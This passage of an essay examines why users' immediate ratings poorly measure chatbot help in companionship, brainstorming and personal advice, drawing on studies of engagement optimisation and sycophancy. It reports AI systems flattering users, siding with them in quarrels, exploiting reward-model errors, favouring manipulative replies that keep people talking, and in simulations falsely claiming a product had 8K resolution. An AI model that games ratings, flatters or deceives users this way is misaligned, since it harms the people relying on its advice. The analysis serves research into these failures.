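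Live evidence is thin, and the main published test is old. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, report experiments at Chai Research, a company whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. The chatbot was a six-billion-parameter model trained on novels and other literature, not on reactions. For each message, the system generated four replies and sent the one that a separate reward model preferred. The researchers compared reward models trained to predict different reactions, with these changes relative to a system that did no selecting:

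| What the reward model predicted | Length of conversations | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will carry on talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Selecting among replies, without changing the chatbot, had a large effect on what people did. In the first two rows, choosing replies that kept people talking made conversations much longer, but choosing replies that people didn't reject was better at bringing them back. That is some reason to think returning users preferred those replies and weren't merely finding it hard to leave. However, Irvine and colleagues didn't measure manipulation, and a reply that made someone stay by sounding hurt would have counted as a success in the first row.

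### A memory of what pleased

Memory can restore the pressure even when the system isn't trained on users' ratings. Suppose the system keeps a note that the nurse gave a thumbs-up after it praised her ear. A model trained only to be helpful will read that note before writing the next story, and may reasonably infer that she likes praise.

Recent experiments on memory are close to this case but don't test it directly. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, then had five models give personal advice with and without information from those conversations. A short profile of the user raised a measure of excessive agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference in GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. Llama 4 Scout did become 15%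 more agreeable after artificial conversations that had nothing to do with the user, so some of the effect may come from having any long conversation in the context.

*Recalling Too Well* (2026) also reports that memory systems made models more sycophantic than giving them the full earlier conversations did. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts notes from a conversation. The conversations were artificial, and the users in them held a factual misconception. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports a milder effect. Personalised models offered more emotional validation and hedged more, but were no readier to accept the user's framing of the problem. OpenAI said in 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

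These results mostly concern memories of what people are like and what they believe. There is still little direct evidence about memories of which answers pleased them, and the size of any effect seems to vary a lot between models.

### Fooling the predictor and working on the person

A later project at Meta helps explain when the incentive does damage that a company would notice. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen successive versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained the model mainly on annotators' choices of the more engaging reply. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased use of the product in week-long live tests.

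Version 12 was the exception. A reward model trained on users' conversations rated its replies better than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, an unusually high win rate, but people who used it engaged 2.9% less. It had also started to use far more emojis. Training had pushed it toward replies that the reward model overrated. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

They also concluded that models predicting users' signals, such as a thumbs-up, were unsuitable for direct training. People tend to skip the button when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and press it when the final answer comes, so the predictor learned to score long answers above questions. People also press the button at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, so the predictor learned to score flattery highly. The team still used two such predictors to help choose which replies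 to train on, which pushes the chatbot in the same direction, but less strongly.

Version 12 failed because it exploited errors in the predictor, and a live test exposed this. A live test doesn't catch a system that influences the user instead, because the user's approval really does rise. This may be why the GPT-4o update passed its live test. A company that relies on such tests will therefore tend to remove emojis and surplus goodbyes but keep any flattery that people enjoy.

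This supports the argument's fourth premise, that a system optimising for reactions has reason to use whatever raises them, and that manipulation sometimes does. Williams and colleagues show a system using manipulation in this way, though only with simulated people. In Meta's experiments with hearts, real users rewarded a change that was partly a trick, but the trick was closer to a misunderstanding than to manipulation. Han and colleagues saw no repetitive goodbyes at a weight of 0.1 but did see them at 0.3, so how hard a company optimises matters a great deal.

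The choice of signal matters at least as much, because it determines which behavior is rewarded. A chatbot trained on hearts learned to say goodbye too soon because people give hearts as they leave. A companion app that selects replies by whether the user will answer has the opposite incentive. When the widower says he is going to bed, the app could favor a sulky reply because it might keep him talking.

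## Brainstorming and ideas that are tested later

A man who asks an AI for ten names for his bicycle repair shop may want two things: to get unstuck after a week without ideas, and to find a name that customers will remember and trust. He knows at once whether the list helped him get unstuck, and nobody can overrule him on that. But he can only guess whether a name will work, because that depends on people who haven't seen it yet. If he gives the list a thumbs-up, the AI company can't tell whether he means that it got him unstuck or that he thinks one of the names will work.

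### Feeling productive and being productive

Long before chatbots, psychologists found that people produce more ideas working alone than in a group, yet are more satisfied with their performance in a group. Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx (2006), in *The illusion of group productivity*, attribute this satisfaction partly to how people experience failures, the moments when they try to think of an idea and can't. A person working alone notices every failure, while working in a group seems to hide some of them. According to The Psychologist, the researchers asked hundreds of students for ways to boost tourism to Utrecht. Students in groups reported fewer failures and more satisfaction than those working alone, but the illusion weakened when group members had to find ideas for different projects.

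A chatbot that always has another suggestion could plausibly hide failures in the same way. *VizCrit* (2026), a study of 36 novice designers, comes close to testing this. AI feedback that proposed solutions supported the quality of their designs and made them feel more creative, but the researchers warn that a sense of progress may have inflated that feeling. Feeling more creative can therefore accompany better work without being a good measure of its quality.

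AI may also help most by offering less than people would happily accept. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, 2026) reports on ten workshops in which 54 people listed the possible effects of AI systems. AI assistance improved the lists for a chatbot companion but not for a system that allocates kidneys. Govers recommends that AI offer hints rather than solutions early on, and only when people are stuck, because teams value coming up with ideas themselves.

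### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

Research ideas allow an unusually clear comparison between how good an idea sounds and how it turns out. In an earlier study, experts judged ideas from a language model more novel than ideas from human researchers. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had people carry out some of these ideas.

In one study, 43 researchers each tested an idea assigned to them at random within topics they had chosen. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. All 43 were new ways of prompting language models, for example to reduce bias or improve coding. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments, and each wrote a short paper on the results. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method itself. Another 58 experts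 then reviewed the projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

The table gives average scores out of 10, before and after the experiments.

| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

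The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures as proposals, but lower on all four after the experiments. The larger fall in the AI ideas' scores is well supported, since it is statistically significant on every measure. The human ideas' lead after the experiments is less certain, because none of the differences is significant when each idea has one average score. Counting each of the 181 reviews separately makes that lead significant on every measure except novelty, but reviews of the same project are not independent evidence.

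Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether a method worked, which reviewers of the proposals had often assumed. They also noticed weaknesses that weren't visible in the proposals, such as missing comparisons and high computing costs. Some AI proposals had excited reviewers with plans for large studies with human judges, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving out the six AI ideas where this happened didn't change the main finding. Most scores given before the experiments correlated only weakly with those given after. For the AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative, so proposals that sounded more exciting tended to get lower excitement scores once they were carried out.

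These reviewers were experts judging ideas in their own field, and they still overrated the model's ideas at first. The man with the bicycle shop is judging names late at night with no experience of naming anything, so his first reaction is probably no more reliable.

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, tested ideas from three models newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Claude 4.5 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5) by having a program write the code and run the experiments. One task was to improve a method for training a small model to do mathematics. The standard method reached 48.0% accuracy, the best of 50 ideas from Claude 4.5 Sonnet reached 60.4%, and a search that fed results back to the model reached 69.4%. The best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment had reached 68.8%. The second task was to speed up the training of a small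 language model. The search cut the time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but the human record was 2.1 minutes.

Newer models produce some ideas that work, at least when a computer can try hundreds and discard the failures. But nobody rated these ideas as proposals first, so the experiment doesn't show whether newer models' ideas still sound better than they are. Other work compares AI ideas with human research but doesn't follow the same ideas from proposal to result. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), proposals from six models fell short of human papers, mainly on execution. Reviewers flagged 86% of the proposals and 39% of the papers as AI-generated, so suspicion of AI may explain part of the gap.

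*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared three AI judges' ratings of research ideas with 25,139 expert ratings. No judge's correlation with the experts exceeded 0.35 on any measure, and the judges gave most ideas similar, slightly above-average scores. A company that trained a model on such a judge's scores to predict which ideas are good would be relying on a poor approximation of expert ratings, which may themselves be poor predictors of results.

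### Better stories that are more alike

Even an idea that works can lose value if many other people have it. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) ran the experiment that most later work builds on. They asked 293 people to each write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some had no AI help, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and others could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories.

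Access to five AI-generated ideas raised ratings of novelty by 8.1% and ratings of usefulness, which included how publishable a story seemed, by 9.0%. Less creative writers gained the most. But the stories in both AI groups were also more similar to each other. This increase in similarity was modest, about a tenth of the range of similarity scores among stories written without AI.

The AI models in that experiment, and in many later ones, are several years old. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (Azad and Baten, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It measured how much a model's answers to one request differed from each other, and divided this by how much people's unaided answers differed. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as people's. For short stories, the ratios were 0.37, 0.49 and 0.45 respectively. For smartphone slogans,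 the task closest to naming a shop, GPT-5.4's ratio was 0.18.

These ratios depend heavily on what counts as similar. When people and models listed unusual uses for everyday objects, Claude's ratio was 0.31 by a general measure of similarity in meaning, but 0.72 when the researchers counted only answers that named the same use. Prompting also affects the ratio. Giving GPT-5.4 a different personality for each slogan raised its ratio from 0.18 to about 0.93. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment with ideas from ten AI personas and found that the resulting stories were as varied as those people wrote without AI.

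People may not write what a model suggests, so *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of dividing the work between people and AI. Participants wrote very short stories or proposed scientific hypotheses, for example to explain why the stars might be vanishing one by one. Copying the AI's answer produced the largest gain in quality and the largest drop in diversity. When the AI supplied ideas and people wrote the final version, the hypotheses were more varied than those of people working alone, and the stories were only slightly less varied. Drawing on five models and many personas also helped in most arrangements.

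### Why no requester can see the loss

Nguyen and colleagues measure diversity as the average difference between two works picked at random. If a share x of people use the AI, diversity is

D(x) = (1 − x)² D_HH + 2x(1 − x) D_HA + x² D_AA.

Here D_HH is the average difference between two works by people without AI, D_AA is the difference between two works made with AI, and D_HA is the difference between a work made with AI and one made without it. Each term compares two works, but the requester sees only one.

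Suppose the man likes the name "Second Wind". His list and his reaction would be the same whether the system suggested that name to nobody else that week or to forty other people opening bicycle shops. Adding up everyone's ratings wouldn't reveal the overlap, even if the ratings were honest, attentive and free of manipulation, because all forty may be equally pleased. The company has all the lists and could measure the overlap, but it would have to compare them deliberately.

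Doshi and Hauser's writers didn't seem to notice the gain either, since those with access to AI ideas did not rate their own stories significantly higher than writers without access rated theirs. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites this experiment and says that each user "experiences AI as enhancing creativity", which is more than the writers' own ratings support.

Who loses from the overlap depends on the request. A shop name is supposed to be distinctive, so a similar name across town makes the man's result worse, even though he can't see that yet. With published stories, much of the loss falls on readers, who have less variety to choose from. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI but the range of stories shrinks. The nurse's bedtime story may involve no loss, because a thousand nurses can fall asleep to nearly the same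 lighthouse story and be no worse off.

Azad and Baten allow for this by multiplying the harm from overlap by the value of being distinctive, which would be about zero for the nurse. In their formula, the share of that value lost when X other people use the same AI system is 1 − e^(−XΔ), where Δ is how much more alike the system's answers are than people's. For GPT-5.4's slogans, Δ is 0.33, which gives a loss of 28% with one other user and 96% with ten. These figures look too precise, because the formula uses a difference in average similarity as if it were the chance that two slogans clash. Customers may not confuse two slogans just because their meanings are similar.

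### Praise for the weakest idea

Suppose the man types in five names of his own, and the assistant calls the weakest, "Bicycle Solutions", inspired. Encouraged, he keeps going for another half hour, thinks of "Second Wind" and gives his shop that name. He is grateful for the help, and it isn't obvious that he has anything to complain about.

Some evidence suggests that undeserved praise can have this effect. Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Trait and State Creative Self-Efficacy on Creative Behavior*, told 84 students at random that they had shown high or low creativity on a test. The students then invented metaphors for words such as "eggshell". Those told they were highly creative were more confident and gave more original answers than the others. But no group received neutral feedback, so the praise may have helped or the criticism may have hurt.

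Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found less benefit from flattery in a more ordinary task. They had 198 people draft two emails, one of them a complaint about the wrong headphones, and revise them with feedback from one of four versions of a chatbot. People whose chatbot was told to put accuracy first expanded their drafts more than those whose chatbot was mildly flattering, but the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions. Across this study and another on political opinions, people found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the rest. A company that followed these ratings would choose more flattery, with no sign that flattery improved the emails. Encouragement may matter more in brainstorming, because proposing a new idea takes more courage than writing a complaint.

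In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) judge the compliment without waiting to see what it leads to. They estimate how much praise a contribution warrants from its quality and what one would expect of the person who made it, and count any praise beyond that as excessive. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised excessively in 41.9% of its responses on moral reasoning but only 0.3% on chemistry. They didn't test brainstorming, but like moral reasoning, it has no answer key.

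On this account, calling "Bicycle Solutions" inspired is excessive, even if the man then thinks of "Second Wind". That seems right, because the good outcome was partly luck. Suppose that, out of 100 people like him, praise persuades 60 to keep going instead of 50, and half of those who keep going think of a good name. Praise then produces five extra good names. But if six of the people who think of a good name choose the weak one anyway, because the assistant called it inspired, the praise has done more harm than good. The man's gratitude isn't enough to show whether praise helps overall, since he doesn't know what happened to the other 99.

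The compliment encouraged him to continue, which was part of the help he needed, since he came because he was stuck. But it also gave him a verdict on a name, which he might use when choosing, and a false verdict would make that choice worse. The assistant could have encouraged him without judging the name, for example by saying truthfully that five names in ten minutes was a good start. Vennemeyer and colleagues cite research that links praise for how someone worked, rather than for the person, with greater persistence.

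Brainstorming groups often agree to hold back criticism until the end. An assistant can do the same without calling a bad idea good, but it should give its honest opinion when the user starts to choose. If the user asks it to call every idea brilliant for ten minutes, it can do that too, because the user knows not to rely on the praise.

The false compliment may have been the only thing that would have kept him going. In that case it helped him, but he still couldn't judge it by how he felt at the time, which shows only whether he felt unstuck. Judging the rest of his request takes a count of his ideas, a comparison with other people's lists, and customers. Some brainstorming has no such later test, as when the nurse asks for ten names for the dog in her bedtime story and the best name is the one she likes.

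## Personal advice whose results come later

Most personal advice can be judged later by its results, unlike the choice of a dog's name in a bedtime story. But when an accountant asks an AI system whether to resign, she rates the answer that same night, before it has had any consequences. She is predicting how the advice will turn out, based partly on what the system has just told her about her prospects.

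Suppose x is one way things could turn out, and U(x) is how much the accountant would value it. If she rates the advice by what she expects from it, her rating on the night is

F = Σ q(x) U(x),

where q(x) is the probability she gives to x after the conversation. The average value to her of following the advice is

H = Σ p(x) U(x),

where p(x) is the real probability of x if she follows it. A system can raise F by giving advice that improves her real chances, provided she recognises this. It can also raise F by making her too optimistic, which changes q and leaves p alone.

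For example, one system tells the user to resign now and dwells on the demand for people with her qualifications. Another tells her to look for a job first and gives a sober account of how long that may take.

| | Resign now | Look for a job first |
|---|---|---|
| If it goes well | New job before the savings run out (worth 9) | New job with no gap in pay (worth 8) |
| If it goes badly | The savings run out (worth 1) | Same manager six months later (worth 4) |
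| Chance of it going well, as she sees it that night | 90% | 60% |
| Real chance of it going well | 50% | 60% |
| Rating on the night (F) | 8.2 | 6.4 |
| Average value in the end (H) | 5.0 | 6.4 |

The advice to resign scores 1.8 points higher on the night but 1.4 points lower in the end. The first system may have misled her without lying, by mentioning the demand for accountants but not how long hiring takes.

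### A good decision that turns out badly

If she is asked again a year later, her rating will depend on luck as well as on the advice. In the example, half of those who resign get an outcome worth 9, which is better than any possible outcome for those who look first. If a company followed up one person from each group, the worse advice would get the higher rating half the time.

People judge decisions by their results even when they know everything the decision-maker knew, a tendency called *outcome bias*. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, along with their outcomes. Across five studies, the students rated the reasoning and the decision-maker more highly when the outcome was good. In the first experiment, almost half the participants rated a decision about treatment more highly when the treatment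 worked than when it failed. That experiment had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 and also found outcome bias.

The accountant could easily make the same mistake. If she takes the advice to look first, and her employer goes bankrupt the following month, she may call it bad advice even though nobody could have predicted the bankruptcy.

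Outcome bias is less of a problem for a company than for the accountant, because luck tends to average out over many users. If 100 people followed each piece of advice in the example and rated it purely by results, the better advice would get the higher average rating more than 99% of the time. But averaging doesn't remove shared luck. In a hiring boom, nearly everyone who resigned would be glad they did, and a system trained on their ratings would keep recommending resignation after the boom ended. The averages also leave out people who don't reply, and someone whose savings ran out may well have stopped using the app that told her to resign.

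### Being told that you were right

Advice can also please people immediately by taking their side in a quarrel. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 AI models do this, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had voted that the writer of every post was in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time on average.

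Reddit votes are an odd standard for good advice. A letter to *Science* questioned the human baselines, and Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. They argued that any single baseline is imperfect because the right comparison depends on whether people expect the AI to be an adviser, an editor or something else.

The experiments on people don't depend on how common flattery is. In one, 800 Americans each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had set the chatbot to either endorse or disapprove of what the person had done. In two more experiments, another 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum and read a single reply. Participants then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

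| Effect of the endorsing reply, compared with the disapproving one | Imagined quarrels | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +2.0 and +1.5 points | +1.0 point |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.5 and −1.0 points | −0.5 points |

In the live chat, people also rated the endorsing chatbot's answers about 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to return to it with similar questions. Many described the endorsing chatbots as objective or fair. Telling people that a reply came from an AI rather than a person lowered their ratings of it but did not significantly weaken its effect on them.

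So the ratings went up as people became less willing to make amends. This doesn't quite show that the endorsing advice was worse. No independent person had judged the conflicts in the live chat, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The study also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. Part of the difference may therefore come from the disapproving replies. The researchers measured what people intended to do at the end of the session, but didn't check whether anyone apologised or whether the friendship recovered.

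A later rating might not expose the problem either. If someone doesn't apologise, a friend may call less often, and the person may never connect this with the chatbot's advice. The friend is harmed too, and the requester's ratings don't measure that directly.

### Two to three weeks after the conversation

People might also close the chat and ignore the advice. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran a trial that followed people for long enough to ask whether they had taken the advice (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). The researchers recruited 2,302 British adults, who each chose health, careers or relationships as a topic, and randomly assigned them to nine groups for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o.

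In eight of the groups, participants talked with the model about a personal problem. These groups covered every combination of three settings: whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for concrete steps, and whether they included the participant's own details and questionnaire answers. The ninth group, the control, talked about hobbies or interests. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later.

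Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the control group, where the model also made suggestions. Giving the model the participant's details raised the first figure slightly, from 73.6% to 77.7%, and the other two settings made no clear difference. People were no less likely to follow high-stakes advice. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed it.

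The researchers combined ten questionnaires, on subjects such as mood, sleep and work, into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than those who had discussed a hobby. At the follow-up, the two groups showed no detectable difference. People who had followed the advice felt better than those who hadn't, but this was equally true in the hobby group. People who act on suggestions may have been ready to make changes anyway.

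The trial supports only the claim that the advice did no more for well-being than a chat about hobbies, although the paper's full title adds that the advice "does not improve their well-being". As in the five-day trial of personalised chatbots, every group talked to a chatbot, so the results can't show what would have happened without one.

Well-being after three weeks is also a crude test of advice. If the accountant is told to look for a job first, she may have sent only two applications by then. Someone who leaves a bad relationship could feel worse in the third week and be grateful a year later. The high figures for following advice are also self-reported. Some people may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, and others may have counted something as minor as going for a walk.

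The trial suggests that when people rate a conversation at its end, they often act soon afterward. It offers little reassurance about bad advice, because the researchers used a filter to replace potentially harmful messages before anyone saw them. The filter replaced only 0.09% of messages, but the trial covered single conversations with people who were not in crisis.

### Ratings from people who seem to have acted

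Companies have far more ratings than follow-up interviews, but some users return to a conversation and mention what happened next. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in conversations with Claude. In the paper, a person is *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are false, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

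A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, the features of a conversation that could lead to one of these results. In the accountant's case, Claude might confirm her suspicion that her manager is plotting against her. It might tell her that loyalty to such a firm is weakness, and she might accept that as a moral verdict. Or it might write a furious resignation letter that she sends unchanged.

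Claude Opus 4.5 classified about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. According to Anthropic's summary, severe potential for false beliefs appeared in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations, for borrowed value judgements in 1 in 2,100, and for actions that conflict with the person's values in 1 in 6,000. Moderate and severe cases together were much more common in some subjects, and made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Users were rarely passive; they asked what to do, or whether they were in the wrong, and usually accepted the answer.

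Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

The pattern changed when there were signs that the harm had occurred. The share of thumbs-up fell well below average when people seemed to have adopted a value judgement that wasn't theirs or acted against their values. Some had sent a romantic interest or a relative a message that Claude had written, and later said things like "it wasn't me".

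This is weaker evidence than it first appears that users' ratings fail to predict how advice will turn out. The researchers compared different conversations rather than asking the same people twice, and they often identified the harmful cases by the user's expressions of regret. People who say they regret taking advice will tend to rate the conversation badly, while someone who sent a message written by Claude and was pleased with the reply would probably not count as a case. The comparison shows that some people come to regret advice of a kind that users generally rate well, but it can't show how many.

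People who seemed to have adopted a false belief, and sometimes to have acted on it, were the exception because they still gave an above-average share of thumbs-up. In about 50 such cases, users had accepted conspiracy theories or come to believe that someone was secretly in love with them. Some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and the consequences included lost money and legal trouble. Most still expressed the belief and showed no regret.

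In the earlier formula, these people are still using the wrong probabilities. A later rating corrects a forecast only if the person has learned what happened and why. If the accountant resigns because she believes her manager is plotting against her, she may regard even a year without work as a lucky escape.

The sample is also limited because few people press the rating buttons, and those who do have probably had an unusually good or bad conversation. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different answer. The classifier processed one conversation at a time, so it missed anyone who felt regret but didn't mention it in that conversation.

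A model trained on such ratings does not necessarily reproduce them exactly. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial requests designed to elicit disempowering answers, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 draft up to 32 answers to each. They then used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to select among the drafts. Selecting from more drafts barely changed the share of disempowering answers. That is better than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would suggest, but the reward model still did little to discourage such answers.

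### Training on simulated hindsight

If ratings come too early, a company could wait for the results, but that would be slow, and some of the bad advice would do real damage first. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose simulating the results and collecting the rating afterwards. They tested the idea on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping version, the chatbot can see a table of three products, and the customer can't. The customer needs one particular feature, such as a screen with 8K resolution. Training works as follows:

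1. A language model playing the customer asks the chatbot about the products.
2. The simulated customer buys one of them or buys nothing.
3. A *world model*, which is a model that predicts what happens next, reveals the result, such as whether the television has an 8K screen.
4. The simulated customer compares two such experiences, knowing how each turned out, and picks the better one.
5. Training makes the chatbot more likely to give the kind of answer that led to the preferred experience.

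Ordinary training on feedback leaves out the third step, so the customer has to guess whether the television is suitable, and the guess depends on what the chatbot said. In the notation above, the ordinary method rewards F and the new one rewards an estimate of H. The chatbot's sales talk isn't an input to the world model, so persuading the customer that the screen is 8K doesn't change the world model's output.

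In the simulations, chatbots trained on immediate ratings earned steadily higher satisfaction ratings while their customers made steadily worse purchases. Some learned to claim falsely that a television had 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues then tried one chatbot of each kind on 200 people. Participants chose whether to buy, rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then keep the item or return it.

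| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who returned the item | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most to a company that relies on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People could hardly tell the two chatbots apart when the conversation ended, although buyers who had used one were nearly three times as likely to want their money back as those who had used the other. In this comparison, unlike the one in Claude's logs, the same people rated the same advice before and after learning the result.

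The study still used only a simulated shop, where participants spent none of their own money and "hindsight" meant reading one fact a moment later. Shopping is also unusually easy to simulate, because the table already contains the answer. A world model that simulated the accountant's resignation would have to predict the job market, her savings and how she gets on with her next manager.

Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate world model gives the chatbot no incentive to mislead, because the model's errors don't depend on what the chatbot says. That seems right about lying, but if the world model overestimates how well resignations generally turn out, the chatbot can still get higher ratings by recommending them.

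### Advice that changes the person who judges it

The method also assumes that what the customer wants doesn't change. Somebody who needs an 8K screen before buying a television still needs one afterwards, so in the formulas p and q differ but U stays the same. Advice can change what a person wants, and therefore U, which is the hardest objection to relying on later ratings.

Suppose the accountant's real choice is between staying to become a partner in her firm and leaving to train as a primary-school teacher. Today she would rate either life 6 out of 10. After ten years in either one, she would value what that life had taught her to value:

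| | Her rating today | Her rating after ten years as a partner | Her rating after ten years as a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life as a partner | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Life as a teacher | 6 | 4 | 8 |

Whichever advice she takes, she will later rate it 8. She isn't deceived about anything, and waiting longer wouldn't help, because the two possible ratings come from versions of her with different standards.

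The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices like this in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if it teaches people something they could not have learned without having it, and *personally transformative* if it changes them enough to revise their core preferences (definitions quoted in Friedman, *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, 2015). Having a first child is Paul's best-known example of both. Prospective parents can't know what it will be like for them, and they can't safely rely on their present preferences, because parenthood may change them.

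Lawyers and economists met the same difficulty when they studied *nudges*, which steer people's choices without forbidding any option. Defenders of nudges often say that a nudge should make people better off as judged by themselves. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, says this criterion works when people already have clear preferences or need help with self-control. The criterion is less clear when people would be content with the results of either of two nudges, or when the nudge produces the preference they later judge it by. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that the criterion has no unique answer for transformative choices, since people might be happy either way.

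If the accountant will be happy with her life whichever of the two pieces of advice she gets, the choice between them may not matter much. But ratings would be just as poor at ruling out a third kind of advice, which leaves her life as it is and lowers her expectations of it.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster called the result an *adaptive preference*, after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox's frustration changes what he wants without his noticing. Suppose the accountant complains every evening that her firm has passed her over for promotion, and the system replies each time that ambitious people are rarely happy. Today she would give another ten years in the same post a rating of 3. A year later, she no longer wants the promotion, rates her life an 8, and thanks the system for its advice.

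Not every lowered expectation is suspect. The widower has to learn to live without his wife, and a friend who helps him do so is not deceiving him. Elster distinguished the fox's change of mind from a deliberate effort to want what one can have, and he regarded the deliberate effort as compatible with autonomy. On this view, it matters whether the accountant decided to care less about promotion or merely found that she did.

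A thumbs-up would look the same whether a user had really changed her mind about wanting a promotion or was only consoling herself for missing it. A company could sometimes check by restoring the option. If her firm offered her the promotion the next year and she took it gladly, she had probably only been consoling herself. If she turned it down, she might really have changed her mind, though a system that had spent a year disparaging ambition could also have made the change last.

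### What an informed self would want

A common reply is that the right judge is the accountant as she would be if fully informed, not as she is today or will be next year.

This works well for the false beliefs in Claude's logs. Someone who ended a friendship because of a conspiracy theory would presumably not endorse that decision if they knew there was no conspiracy. It also works for the resignation, where the accountant mainly lacks facts about the job market and her savings. A company can't consult a fully informed user, but it can ask whether the user would still give a thumbs-up after learning what the system knows.

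It works less well for the choice between partner and teacher. Before choosing, she can find out the pay, the hours and how many new teachers leave within five years. But on Paul's view, she can't find out what being a teacher is like without becoming one. If being informed includes knowing that, her informed self must have been a teacher, and the experience will have changed what she wants. An adviser who had lived both lives might do better. But someone who taught for ten years before becoming a partner may want different things from someone who did it in the other order, and it isn't clear which of them should speak for her.

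She could instead ask former accountants who became teachers, or have a chatbot summarise what hundreds of them have said. This would help her avoid obvious mistakes. But if the former accountants love teaching and the partners love being partners, their answers reproduce the table. It would also help to hear from those who left teaching after a year, and a summary that omitted them would make teaching sound better than it is.

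A stricter reply adds the earlier-self test, so advice must satisfy both the person who receives it and the person she becomes. This combined test allows both careers but rules out the campaign against ambition, because the accountant would rate its result only 3 today. Like the earlier-self test alone, though, it could have ruled out the piano lessons.

Paul's own answer is to base such a choice on the desire for discovery rather than on a forecast of well-being. Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience* quotes Paul as writing that even choices that lead to hardship "are not without revelation". On this view, the accountant should ask herself whether she wants to discover what teaching is like and who she would become, which she can answer now. This approach is less helpful to someone who has children to support and mainly wants to know whether she'll be all right. It also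 gives a company nothing to train on, because advice that led to misery could still have been revealing.

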